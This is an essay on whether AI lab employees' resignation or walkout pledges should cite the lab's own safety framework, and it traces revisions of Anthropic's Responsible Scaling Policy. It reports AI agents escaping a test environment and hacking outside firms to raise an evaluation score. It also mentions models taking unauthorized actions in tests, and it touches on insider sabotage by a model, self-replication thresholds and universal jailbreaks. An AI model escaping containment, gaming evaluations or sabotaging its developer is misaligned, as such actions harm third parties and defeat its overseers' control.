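# Tying AI Lab Employee Pledges to the Lab's Own Safety Framework

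## What safety frameworks promise and what a conditional pledge is

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when one of its models reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Employees of such companies sometimes consider pledging to stop work, resign or speak out if their employer crosses a line. They can define that line themselves or take it from the framework, where the company has already said what it considers too dangerous to do without safeguards.

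### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on what Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls an if-then commitment. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay developing or releasing the model if they aren't ready. X is the capability threshold, and Y is the set of safeguards it requires.

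In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this likely means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the threshold is near.

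Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached the threshold, because that would mean giving novices the model and some basic equipment and seeing whether they built and released the weapon. Developers mostly use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably can't coach anyone through doing this, but a good result doesn't settle whether it can, so the company has to make a judgment. The company's formal finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold is called a determination. Employees who tie a pledge to the threshold also tie it to that determination unless they name somebody else to decide.

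### Where frameworks came from and who has one

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19 of that year. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols. It said perhaps the most notable part was a commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

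METR published a general account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. METR wanted a developer to state which observations would show that going on was unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test for early warnings, and whether it was prepared to pause if the protections weren't ready. It also wanted accountability, which included not changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way. So METR saw from the start that a company might avoid breaking its policy by rewriting it.

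METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, so it also proposed that a policy might let a company continue past its limits if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing it. A passage like this, which makes a company's commitment depend on what other developers do, is a competitor clause. METR's condition, which matters to anyone drafting a pledge, was that a company invoking the clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is doing so and that its scaling is no longer safe.

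METR expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and presented them as a first step companies could take before regulation arrived.

Other companies followed, some of them under diplomatic pressure. Sixteen agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least twelve and says the number more than doubled during 2025. Several signatories, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had still not published a framework when METR compiled its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

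The documents differ in which commitments a pledge can draw on. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not development, so staff there who wanted to act over a training run could not have cited a promise about training. All twelve companies included provisions for updating their documents.

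Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0 in February 2026. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish one. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. The companies still write the contents and can change them. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 changed the policy substantially. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the main reason Anthropic gave was that the level of risk depends on every leading developer and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

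*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to determine afterward whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. As legal deadlines approached in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or any clear statement of who decides. This makes a pledge hard to apply, because signers may not be able to tell whether the company has broken a commitment and they now have to quit.

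### The parts of a conditional pledge

A conditional pledge is a commitment by employees, individually or together, to act if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Its drafters have to decide what the trigger is, who may sign, what the signers will do and how many must join before anyone is bound. They set a minimum number because a researcher who walks out alone faces all the consequences and changes little, while several hundred who walk out together might stop a project.

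*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, sketches a pledge whose only condition is the number of signers. It is meant for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If at least N employees at each lab sign, each signer will "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The post leaves N and K open and proposes surveying lab employees to find out whether any version would attract enough of them.

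Walking away could mean taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to the office and refusing to do anything except safety work. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organizers would keep the names confidential until the numbers were reached. In the meantime, a website would show running totals for each lab, with the labs' names disguised.

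Nothing in this trigger refers to what a company does. A lab could ignore its safety framework without bringing the stoppage any closer, unless that angered more people into signing, and the stoppage could begin even if every lab had kept every commitment. That fits the proposal's purpose, which is to slow the race for a while and get governments to pay attention. A numerical trigger is also easy for anyone to check. Signers could lose their jobs, and the post notes that foreign staff on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. They need to know exactly when they must act on their pledge, and a public tally would make that clear. But signers can't use a count to hold their employer to anything. The post asks, "should the condition be of a different shape?"

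Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, has published very different conditions. In a LessWrong discussion that began before the February 2026 revision, Hatfield-Dodds described personal commitments, some written before joining the company in 2021 and others when a topic came up later, and listed four grounds for quitting. Three were concluding that Anthropic was on net bad for the world, losing trust in the integrity of its leadership, and the abolition, without a good replacement, of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is entitled to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. The other concerns the safety framework: "Severe or willful violation of our RSP, or misleading the public about it."

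One person can make this pledge and act on it alone, without a minimum number of signers or any coordination. Hatfield-Dodds called some of the lines hard, meaning that a given event is enough to cross them, and others soft, meaning that they depend on the writer's best judgment at the time, and ruled out pay and pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet. Another commenter soon asked whether "severe or willful" applied only to violations of the policy or also to misleading the public about it. The commenter thought that Anthropic had somewhat willfully, though not severely, misled people about the policy in the past, so the answer could determine whether Anthropic had already crossed the line.

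Public commitments that cite a framework are rare, and this list appears to be the only clear example from an employee of a leading lab. Other staff protests have taken different forms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing it did not commit anyone to resign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired how carefully the drafters separated preparing for a later intervention from calling for one now, which let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned outright, rather than pledging to resign if some condition were met, and urged others to follow,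 according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

### Breaking a framework and weakening it

A group could combine the collective form of the May proposal with Hatfield-Dodds's reference to company policy by writing a trigger such as "the lab trains past its stated threshold without its stated safeguards." Because of the word "stated", readers must look in another document to find the threshold and the safeguards. A trigger's anchor is the outside text it relies on for its content, which here is the lab's safety framework.

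This is a breach trigger, which fires when the company fails to do what its framework says. Suppose a lab has promised that if a model can coach a novice through making a bioweapon, the lab will not train it further until the weights are secured against theft. If the lab's testers find that its latest model can do this, and the lab carries on training before the security work is finished, the signers must act.

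Suppose instead that management deletes the security requirement a month before the tests. The model, the training run and the half-finished security are the same, but the lab has not violated the current text. A weakening trigger covers this case because it applies when the company changes its framework to require less of itself. The signers would have had to act on the day of the edit. A lab that relies on a competitor clause already in its framework sets off neither kind of trigger, since it has followed the text and has not changed it.

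After version 3.0 came out, another commenter asked Hatfield-Dodds why the new version was not itself a willful violation. Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions," and gave examples of serious violations. One was breaking the commitments to pause and take safety measures that apply when Anthropic is in the lead. Another was going ahead, without approval from the board and the Trust, on the argument that the company adds little to existing risk. The rest were putting knowingly misleading material in a risk report, redacting too much from the copies for outside reviewers, and retaliating against somebody who reports noncompliance. Most of these would be hard to see from outside the company, and some would be hard for most employees to see.

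Hatfield-Dodds wrote that a bad revision could still have led to a resignation under the softer lines about trust in the leadership or the company's net effect on the world. Version 3.0 did not, because Hatfield-Dodds thought it was a better response to the circumstances than the earlier versions.

A critic in the same discussion was unpersuaded, guessing that most people had understood the promise not to release dangerous systems as "we won't do this," with no exception for announcing a change of mind first. If those people were right, the revision broke an implied promise to keep the promise. If they were wrong, Anthropic had let much of the public keep believing something false, which falls under the second half of Hatfield-Dodds's own condition. The argument depends on a guess about what readers believed. Still, two people reading the same thirteen words disagreed about whether the company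 had already triggered the condition, and a pledge with several hundred signers would have no single author to settle such a disagreement.

Adding a weakening trigger would answer the critic, but the drafters would have to say which edits count as weakening. Signers bound to walk out over every edit would walk out over repairs too. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects to treating any change as bad in itself and wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He writes that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change any policy at all. Drafters at Anthropic would have had many edits to classify, since METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the company's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

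## Deciding whether to tie a pledge to the company's own framework

The drafters of a pledge can write an independent red line, which states what the company must not do without referring to the company's framework. They can instead tie the pledge to the framework, or include both kinds of trigger.

For the bioweapon threshold, an anchored trigger might read, "The company trains a model past its stated biological threshold without the safeguards it has stated for that threshold." An independent trigger might read, "The company trains a model that can coach a novice through making a bioweapon, while storing the model's weights where a criminal group could steal them." A combined pledge would join the two triggers with "or".

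The independent version takes a lot of work to draft, though it looks more direct. Its drafters need to decide what counts as a novice, how much coaching to allow, who runs the test and which thieves the storage has to withstand. The company's staff have usually spent months on such questions already.

### The case for citing the company's text

Management will find it much harder to dismiss a requirement it wrote, approved and published than a demand employees came up with, which it can say exaggerates the risk or ignores the cost. The argument narrows to whether the company did what it promised, and colleagues who would never join a protest about AI risk may still care about that.

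Lab employees disagree widely about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Nolan reported in September 2026. Plenty of engineers wouldn't sign a pledge that rested on that estimate, but an if-then pledge lets them set it aside. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, points out that people who disagree about the danger can still support commitments that apply only if the danger appears. An employee who doubts that a model will ever reach the biological threshold can sign the same pledge as one who expects it next year, because the doubter expects the pledge to require little of them.

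The July statement to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggests that a text can gather wide support when it avoids such disagreements. It drew more than 1,100 signatures within about a day. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

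The signers agreed on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz attributes this range of signers to the drafters' choice of "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and to their decision not to spell out the worst outcomes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called the result soft-pedaling. Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments today or machines that replace humanity later. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the drafters were right to keep it that way.

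The statement contains no trigger. Drafters of a pledge can follow it in leaving out why people are signing, but they need to specify what has to happen for the pledge to take effect.

They should also expect fewer people to sign a promise to walk out than signed the statement, because it is a much bigger commitment. The statement's signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement, so their employees took little risk by signing it.

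Anchoring also has practical advantages. The framework is public, so new signers can read the standard before joining, and journalists can check it afterward. It covers far more than volunteers could draft in their spare time. The company produces much of the evidence, because its staff run the tests, its managers decide whether thresholds have been crossed, and it publishes at least some of the results. If a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold and then describes safeguards weaker than those it promised, anyone can show the breach without leaked information. Signers with an independent red line might have to run their own tests or persuade everyone that the company's results meet a definition the company never used.

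### The case against

The company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its original commitment to pause. A company can also change how it carries out the framework without changing the text. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement might work better or worse, but a pledge triggered by a breach of the framework wouldn't take effect over this change unless OpenAI had promised in the framework to keep such a team.

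The framework's standard may also be too low. The median framework scored only 18 percent in the 2025 assessment of twelve companies. A company could keep every promise in such a framework and still take risks that its employees find intolerable. Nolan quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as objecting to "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A company can do that while following its framework. Citing the framework in a pledge may even help such a company, because several hundred employees who promise to quit if it violates its framework seem to be telling the public that the framework is good enough.

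A pledge that spans several companies can also penalize the company that promised more, because frameworks differ. Suppose employees at two labs promise to quit if their employer breaks its framework. The first lab has promised to halt training if its security isn't ready, while the second has promised only to withhold release, as METR found was the case at Amazon and xAI. Both then train equally dangerous models with equally poor security. Signers at the first lab must leave, while those at the second keep working, perhaps on the model that will overtake the first lab's.

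That result would be especially awkward for people who want a general slowdown, since *Pacing the Frontier* itself attributes the companies' reluctance to slow down alone to competitive pressure. A red line worded the same way at every lab would apply equally to all signers.

### When a breach is harmless and a dangerous act is allowed

Even a firm, well-drafted framework is only a proxy for safety, because a violation may endanger no one and a company can still endanger people while following the framework. The examples in the table are invented.

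| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the framework** | The company keeps training a model that can coach a novice through making a bioweapon, before finishing the security work it promised. | The company finishes a scheduled test three days late, and the model scores far below the threshold. |
| **Follows the framework** | Agents escape from a test and break into another firm's servers, at a company that has no rule in its framework about isolating tests. | The company tests a weak model on time, finds it well below every threshold and releases it. |

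A breach trigger applies in both cells of the top row. People would have to resign over the late test, which was a scheduling error, unless the drafters had limited the trigger to serious breaches. Hatfield-Dodds did this with the words "severe or willful", but people can argue over which breaches fit those words, and a written standard was supposed to avoid such arguments about judgment. The trigger would not apply to the escaped agents, so nobody would be obliged to act.

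Something close to that case happened at OpenAI in 2026. Axios reported that on July 21 OpenAI revealed its agents had left a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter.

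Employees who had pledged to act if OpenAI breached its Preparedness Framework would have had to find a passage the company had broken, and then agree on what it meant. If their red line had instead been "one of the company's models breaks into an outside system without permission", they would have known on the day of the announcement whether it had been crossed.

But that red line is easy to write after July 2026. Drafters in 2023 might well have focused on bioweapons and left it out. Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions during tests, so the same red line could have led staff to leave two labs at once, regardless of what each lab had done to prevent or correct the accident. Independent red lines can also fail, and no company specialists revise them as new dangers appear.

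Drafters can reduce the harm from both errors by attaching different actions to different triggers. A minor breach might oblige signers to ask for a public explanation within two weeks. They would stop work only if the breach removed a safeguard that the company had called necessary, or if an event on their own short list occurred. After the late test, signers would therefore ask the company for an embarrassing explanation but keep working.

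### Whether such pledges discourage firm promises

A serious objection to tying a pledge to the company's own safety framework is that if employees threaten to walk out when the company breaks a promise, the company has a reason to promise less.

Tying a pledge to the company's own framework can give the company a reason to weaken that framework. Suppose a firm commitment to pause brings a company 10 units of benefit, by attracting recruits and reassuring governments, and does 6 units of harm, by reducing its flexibility. The company makes the commitment. Several hundred employees then pledge to leave if the company breaks it. Management estimates a one-in-ten chance that it will someday have to break the commitment, and that a walkout would do 100 units of harm. This adds 10 units of expected harm, bringing the total to 16, which is more than the benefit. At the next revision, the company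 changes "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing".

If a company loosens its framework in response to a pledge, regulators and journalists also lose a standard they were using. Other companies see that firmer promises expose them to a greater threat from their employees, and keep their own wording loose. This kind of pledge puts no pressure on a lab that never promised anything, so the burden falls on whichever company was most willing to commit itself.

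Nobody can yet measure whether pledges tied to a company's framework lead the company to soften it, because hardly anyone has made such a pledge. The low scores for clarity date from before any employee pledge was significant enough to concern a company, and Anthropic's main reason for its February 2026 revision was competition from other developers. Pledges therefore can't explain why today's frameworks are soft, though they could make future ones softer.

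The more likely the company thinks it is to break a promise, the more the pledge deters it from making one. If management fully intends to keep a promise and expects to be able to, the one-in-ten chance shrinks toward zero and the pledge deters it very little. The pledge is most likely to discourage promises that the company half expects to abandon, and the public gains less from having these in writing. The objection still has some force, because an honest company may hesitate when it can't predict what its rivals will do, and a qualified promise from that company could still be worth having.

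Recruitment, however, gives a company a reason to keep its commitments strong. Many people take safety jobs because of what a company claims to stand for, and they can read the framework before accepting an offer. A company that severely weakens its commitments to protect itself from its current employees may find it harder to hire new ones. This pressure is smaller if every lab's commitments are equally weak, because applicants have no better option.

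A company's concern for its reputation, including among investors, could also push it toward firm promises or away from them. AI Lab Watch argues that labs should announce good safety measures as well as take them, partly because they get credit for it and their rivals may follow. That credit is hard to earn with a promise to "consider" something. But both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and Nolan notes that they would have to disclose their risks to investors. Their lawyers would probably prefer not to have to disclose that a particular paragraph of the safety framework could lead researchers to leave.

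California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. A company covered by the law therefore can't escape a pledge by withdrawing the document, but it can still fill the document with soft language.

A combined pledge goes further, because it changes what the company gains by being vague. Suppose the drafters add their own red line, which covers the same danger and applies whatever the company has written. In the example, management now faces the same one-in-ten chance of a walkout with or without the firm commitment. The expected loss of 10 therefore no longer affects the choice, and the company again weighs a benefit of 10 against a loss of 6. If the signers' line is stricter than the company's promise would have been, management even has a reason to offer a firm promise in exchange for a milder line.

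The arithmetic works only if management believes that people would leave over the red line. It also doesn't address the many smaller commitments that no red line covers. For those, drafters can follow AI Lab Watch in distinguishing a company's plans from its binding commitments, and exclude the plans from the pledge's trigger. If abandoning a plan could trigger the pledge, a company might stop disclosing its plans.

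### Whether an appeal to company policy protects staff

OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026 gives reason to doubt that citing a company's own rules makes employees harder to punish, although the two sides disagree about what happened.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

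OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations but gave no specifics. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

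Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to act within those policies "as they then stood". Korbak said separately that talking to METR "was my job", and that OpenAI had explained the dismissal only verbally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR.

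Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given Wang for recruiting. The letter says that Wang had asked the IT department to remove the access but the department failed to do so, and that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message, Wang reported it within minutes. The three denied being the source of a press leak about OpenAI's models and say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

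Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details of the alleged violations. Both sides appealed to company policy. OpenAI cited its rules on information, and the researchers cited the working norms of the time. They also urged OpenAI to keep its public commitments, including Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI decided which policy governed the case and whether the three researchers had broken it.

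None of the three is known to have signed a conditional pledge, and they weren't accusing OpenAI of violating the Preparedness Framework, so the episode doesn't show how a company would treat signers who allege a breach. It does show a danger of making a pledge depend on a breach. Signers who want to know whether their employer has kept its word will be tempted to look through internal documents, compare notes across teams and ask outside experts, and a company can treat each of these as mishandling information. OpenAI had taken similar action in 2024, when it fired two researchers, one of them on a safety team, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

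Drafters can lower the risk by basing the trigger only on what the company has published, or on a finding by a named outside body that already has lawful access. They should also keep the list of signers confidential until enough people have joined, as the May 2026 proposal on LessWrong would do. Otherwise the company could dismiss signers one at a time and keep the pledge from taking effect.

The law offers some protection to people who report a breach. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks who report a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This is an advantage of tying a pledge to the framework, since breaking the framework may also break the law, while crossing a red line the signers wrote themselves may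 not. But the protection covers only reports to those recipients, so it doesn't cover refusing to work or messaging a friend at an outside safety group.

Political support is even less certain. Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman in an October 29 letter to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter doesn't oblige the company to agree.

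### Which choice suits which group

A pledge that cites only the company's framework works best within a single company whose framework contains at least one firm, checkable commitment that the signers consider strict enough. It suits a group whose members disagree about AI risk and would never settle on their own definition. The signers also need evidence they can see without breaking confidentiality rules, and some protection against the company editing the framework to escape its commitments. If the framework mostly states intentions, the signers will argue for years without a clear point at which to act.

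An independent red line is the better choice for a pledge across several labs, and for people who think the companies' standards are too low. It needs to name an event that outsiders can recognize, such as a model breaking into another firm's systems, rather than something like "unacceptable risk". Fewer people will probably sign, because signers have to accept the drafters' view of what is dangerous.

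A combined pledge makes most sense for a large group at a single company, where management is likely to take the threat seriously enough to change the framework's wording. The framework can supply the detailed standard, and one or two red lines can cover the worst dangers in case the company weakens the framework or never addressed them. It is better not to add more, because each extra red line gives somebody a reason not to sign. Employees at other labs can join by adopting the same red lines, with a separate breach trigger for each company's framework.

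## How Anthropic's policy has changed since 2023

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more and more often. Version 2.0 came thirteen months after version 1.0. In 2026 the company released five versions in 134 days, from the rewrite of February 24 to version 3.4 on July 8. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

Anthropic explains its changes in a changelog but doesn't grade them as stricter or looser. The grades in the last column come from comparing the old rules with the new ones.

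| Version | In force from | Main changes | What it demands of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint, fixed tests go, AI research threshold arrives | Less on testing, more on internal reports |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold, no duty to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
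| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Less |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Recommendations, public goals and Risk Reports replace the commitment to pause | Much less on pausing, more on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Automated research threshold redefined | Hard to compare |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | More |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Mixed |
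| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Automated research threshold redefined again, fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Mostly less |

### Version 1.0 and the AI Safety Levels

Version 1.0 sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 safeguards were stricter than ASL-2 safeguards and applied to more capable models. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained that it had described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

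The first version also set specific numbers. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, devote 1 percent of compute to elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), and leave a buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. These rules would have worked very well in a pledge, since anyone who knew the dates could tell whether a test was late.

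### Version 2.0 loosens the tests

Anthropic missed some of those rules within a year. On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a list of four lapses:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced a placeholder autonomy test with a different one, although an ambiguous passage could have required it to amend the policy first.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
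- In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nothing on the list suggests otherwise. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests. But in three of the four cases, the company's remedy included rewriting the rule it had not met. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. Anthropic said that a three-month cycle made teams test often instead of thoroughly, and that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer. These reasons are plausible, but both changes make the policy less demanding.

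Version 2.0 also changed the autonomy threshold. Under version 1.0, a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help, automatically required stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 made this threshold a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, the company evaluates it further and speeds up preparation of stronger safeguards, but no new standard applies automatically. In the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it set the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and has since concluded that these abilities, at the levels first considered, didn't call for ASL-3.

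That may well be right, but an employee who had pledged to act if Anthropic trained a self-replicating model without ASL-3 safeguards would still have lost the trigger for that pledge, for a reason unrelated to bad faith.

Version 2.0 also dropped prespecified tests. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case, using the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In principle, this is a heavier burden, since passing a list of tests is no longer enough. But it is also much harder for outsiders to check, because they have to judge the strength of an argument rather than see whether a model failed a test.

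Several safeguards became less specific in the same way. The ASL-3 standard had listed particular technical measures, but version 2.0 instead stated the outcomes they should achieve. Anthropic published a detailed plan for ASL-3, with four layers of defense against misuse and a long list of security controls, but called these descriptions "non-binding". Anthropic also removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, which means training a copycat model on another model's outputs, because models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to justify the protection. Access controls and monitoring replaced intensive adversarial testing for internal use and trusted outside users, but a general release still required that testing.

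Other changes went in the opposite direction. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, internal critique of those reports, and input from outside experts. It gave more duties to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who implements the policy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes all of these changes to a year of practice and to borrowing from risk management in other high-consequence industries.

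### Two small revisions in 2025

Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor updates. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. More thresholds with more detailed safeguards make a policy stricter.

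The same revision removed Anthropic's commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would never reach ASL-3 without knowing how to recognize ASL-4. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive grouped in neat levels, so defining a whole level in advance added needless complexity. The new commitment requires only a review, which can end with no new thresholds.

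Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 on its update page mentions the new review but not the duty it replaced. Only the changelog inside the policy mentions that duty. As of May 2026, the update page linked redlines, which mark every altered word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, where most of the important deletions occurred. An employee who wants to know what was removed in those versions has to compare the documents.

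In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the set of attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The company therefore no longer had to secure its model weights against, for example, a skilled engineer acting alone or an ordinary employee recruited by a foreign government.

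Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view they add little to the risk. For the AI research threshold, its main worry was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

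The revision took effect on May 14, 2025, days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. If the company's defenses against insiders weren't ready, it would have been in breach under the old footnote but not under the new one. Anthropic's publications about the revision don't establish whether the defenses were ready. The edit to the footnote could therefore have determined whether a pledge tied to a breach of ASL-3 security was triggered.

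### What version 3.0 replaced

Before February 2026, the policy opened with a promise that did not mention competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides that promise between two columns of a table. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other lists recommendations for every developer, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

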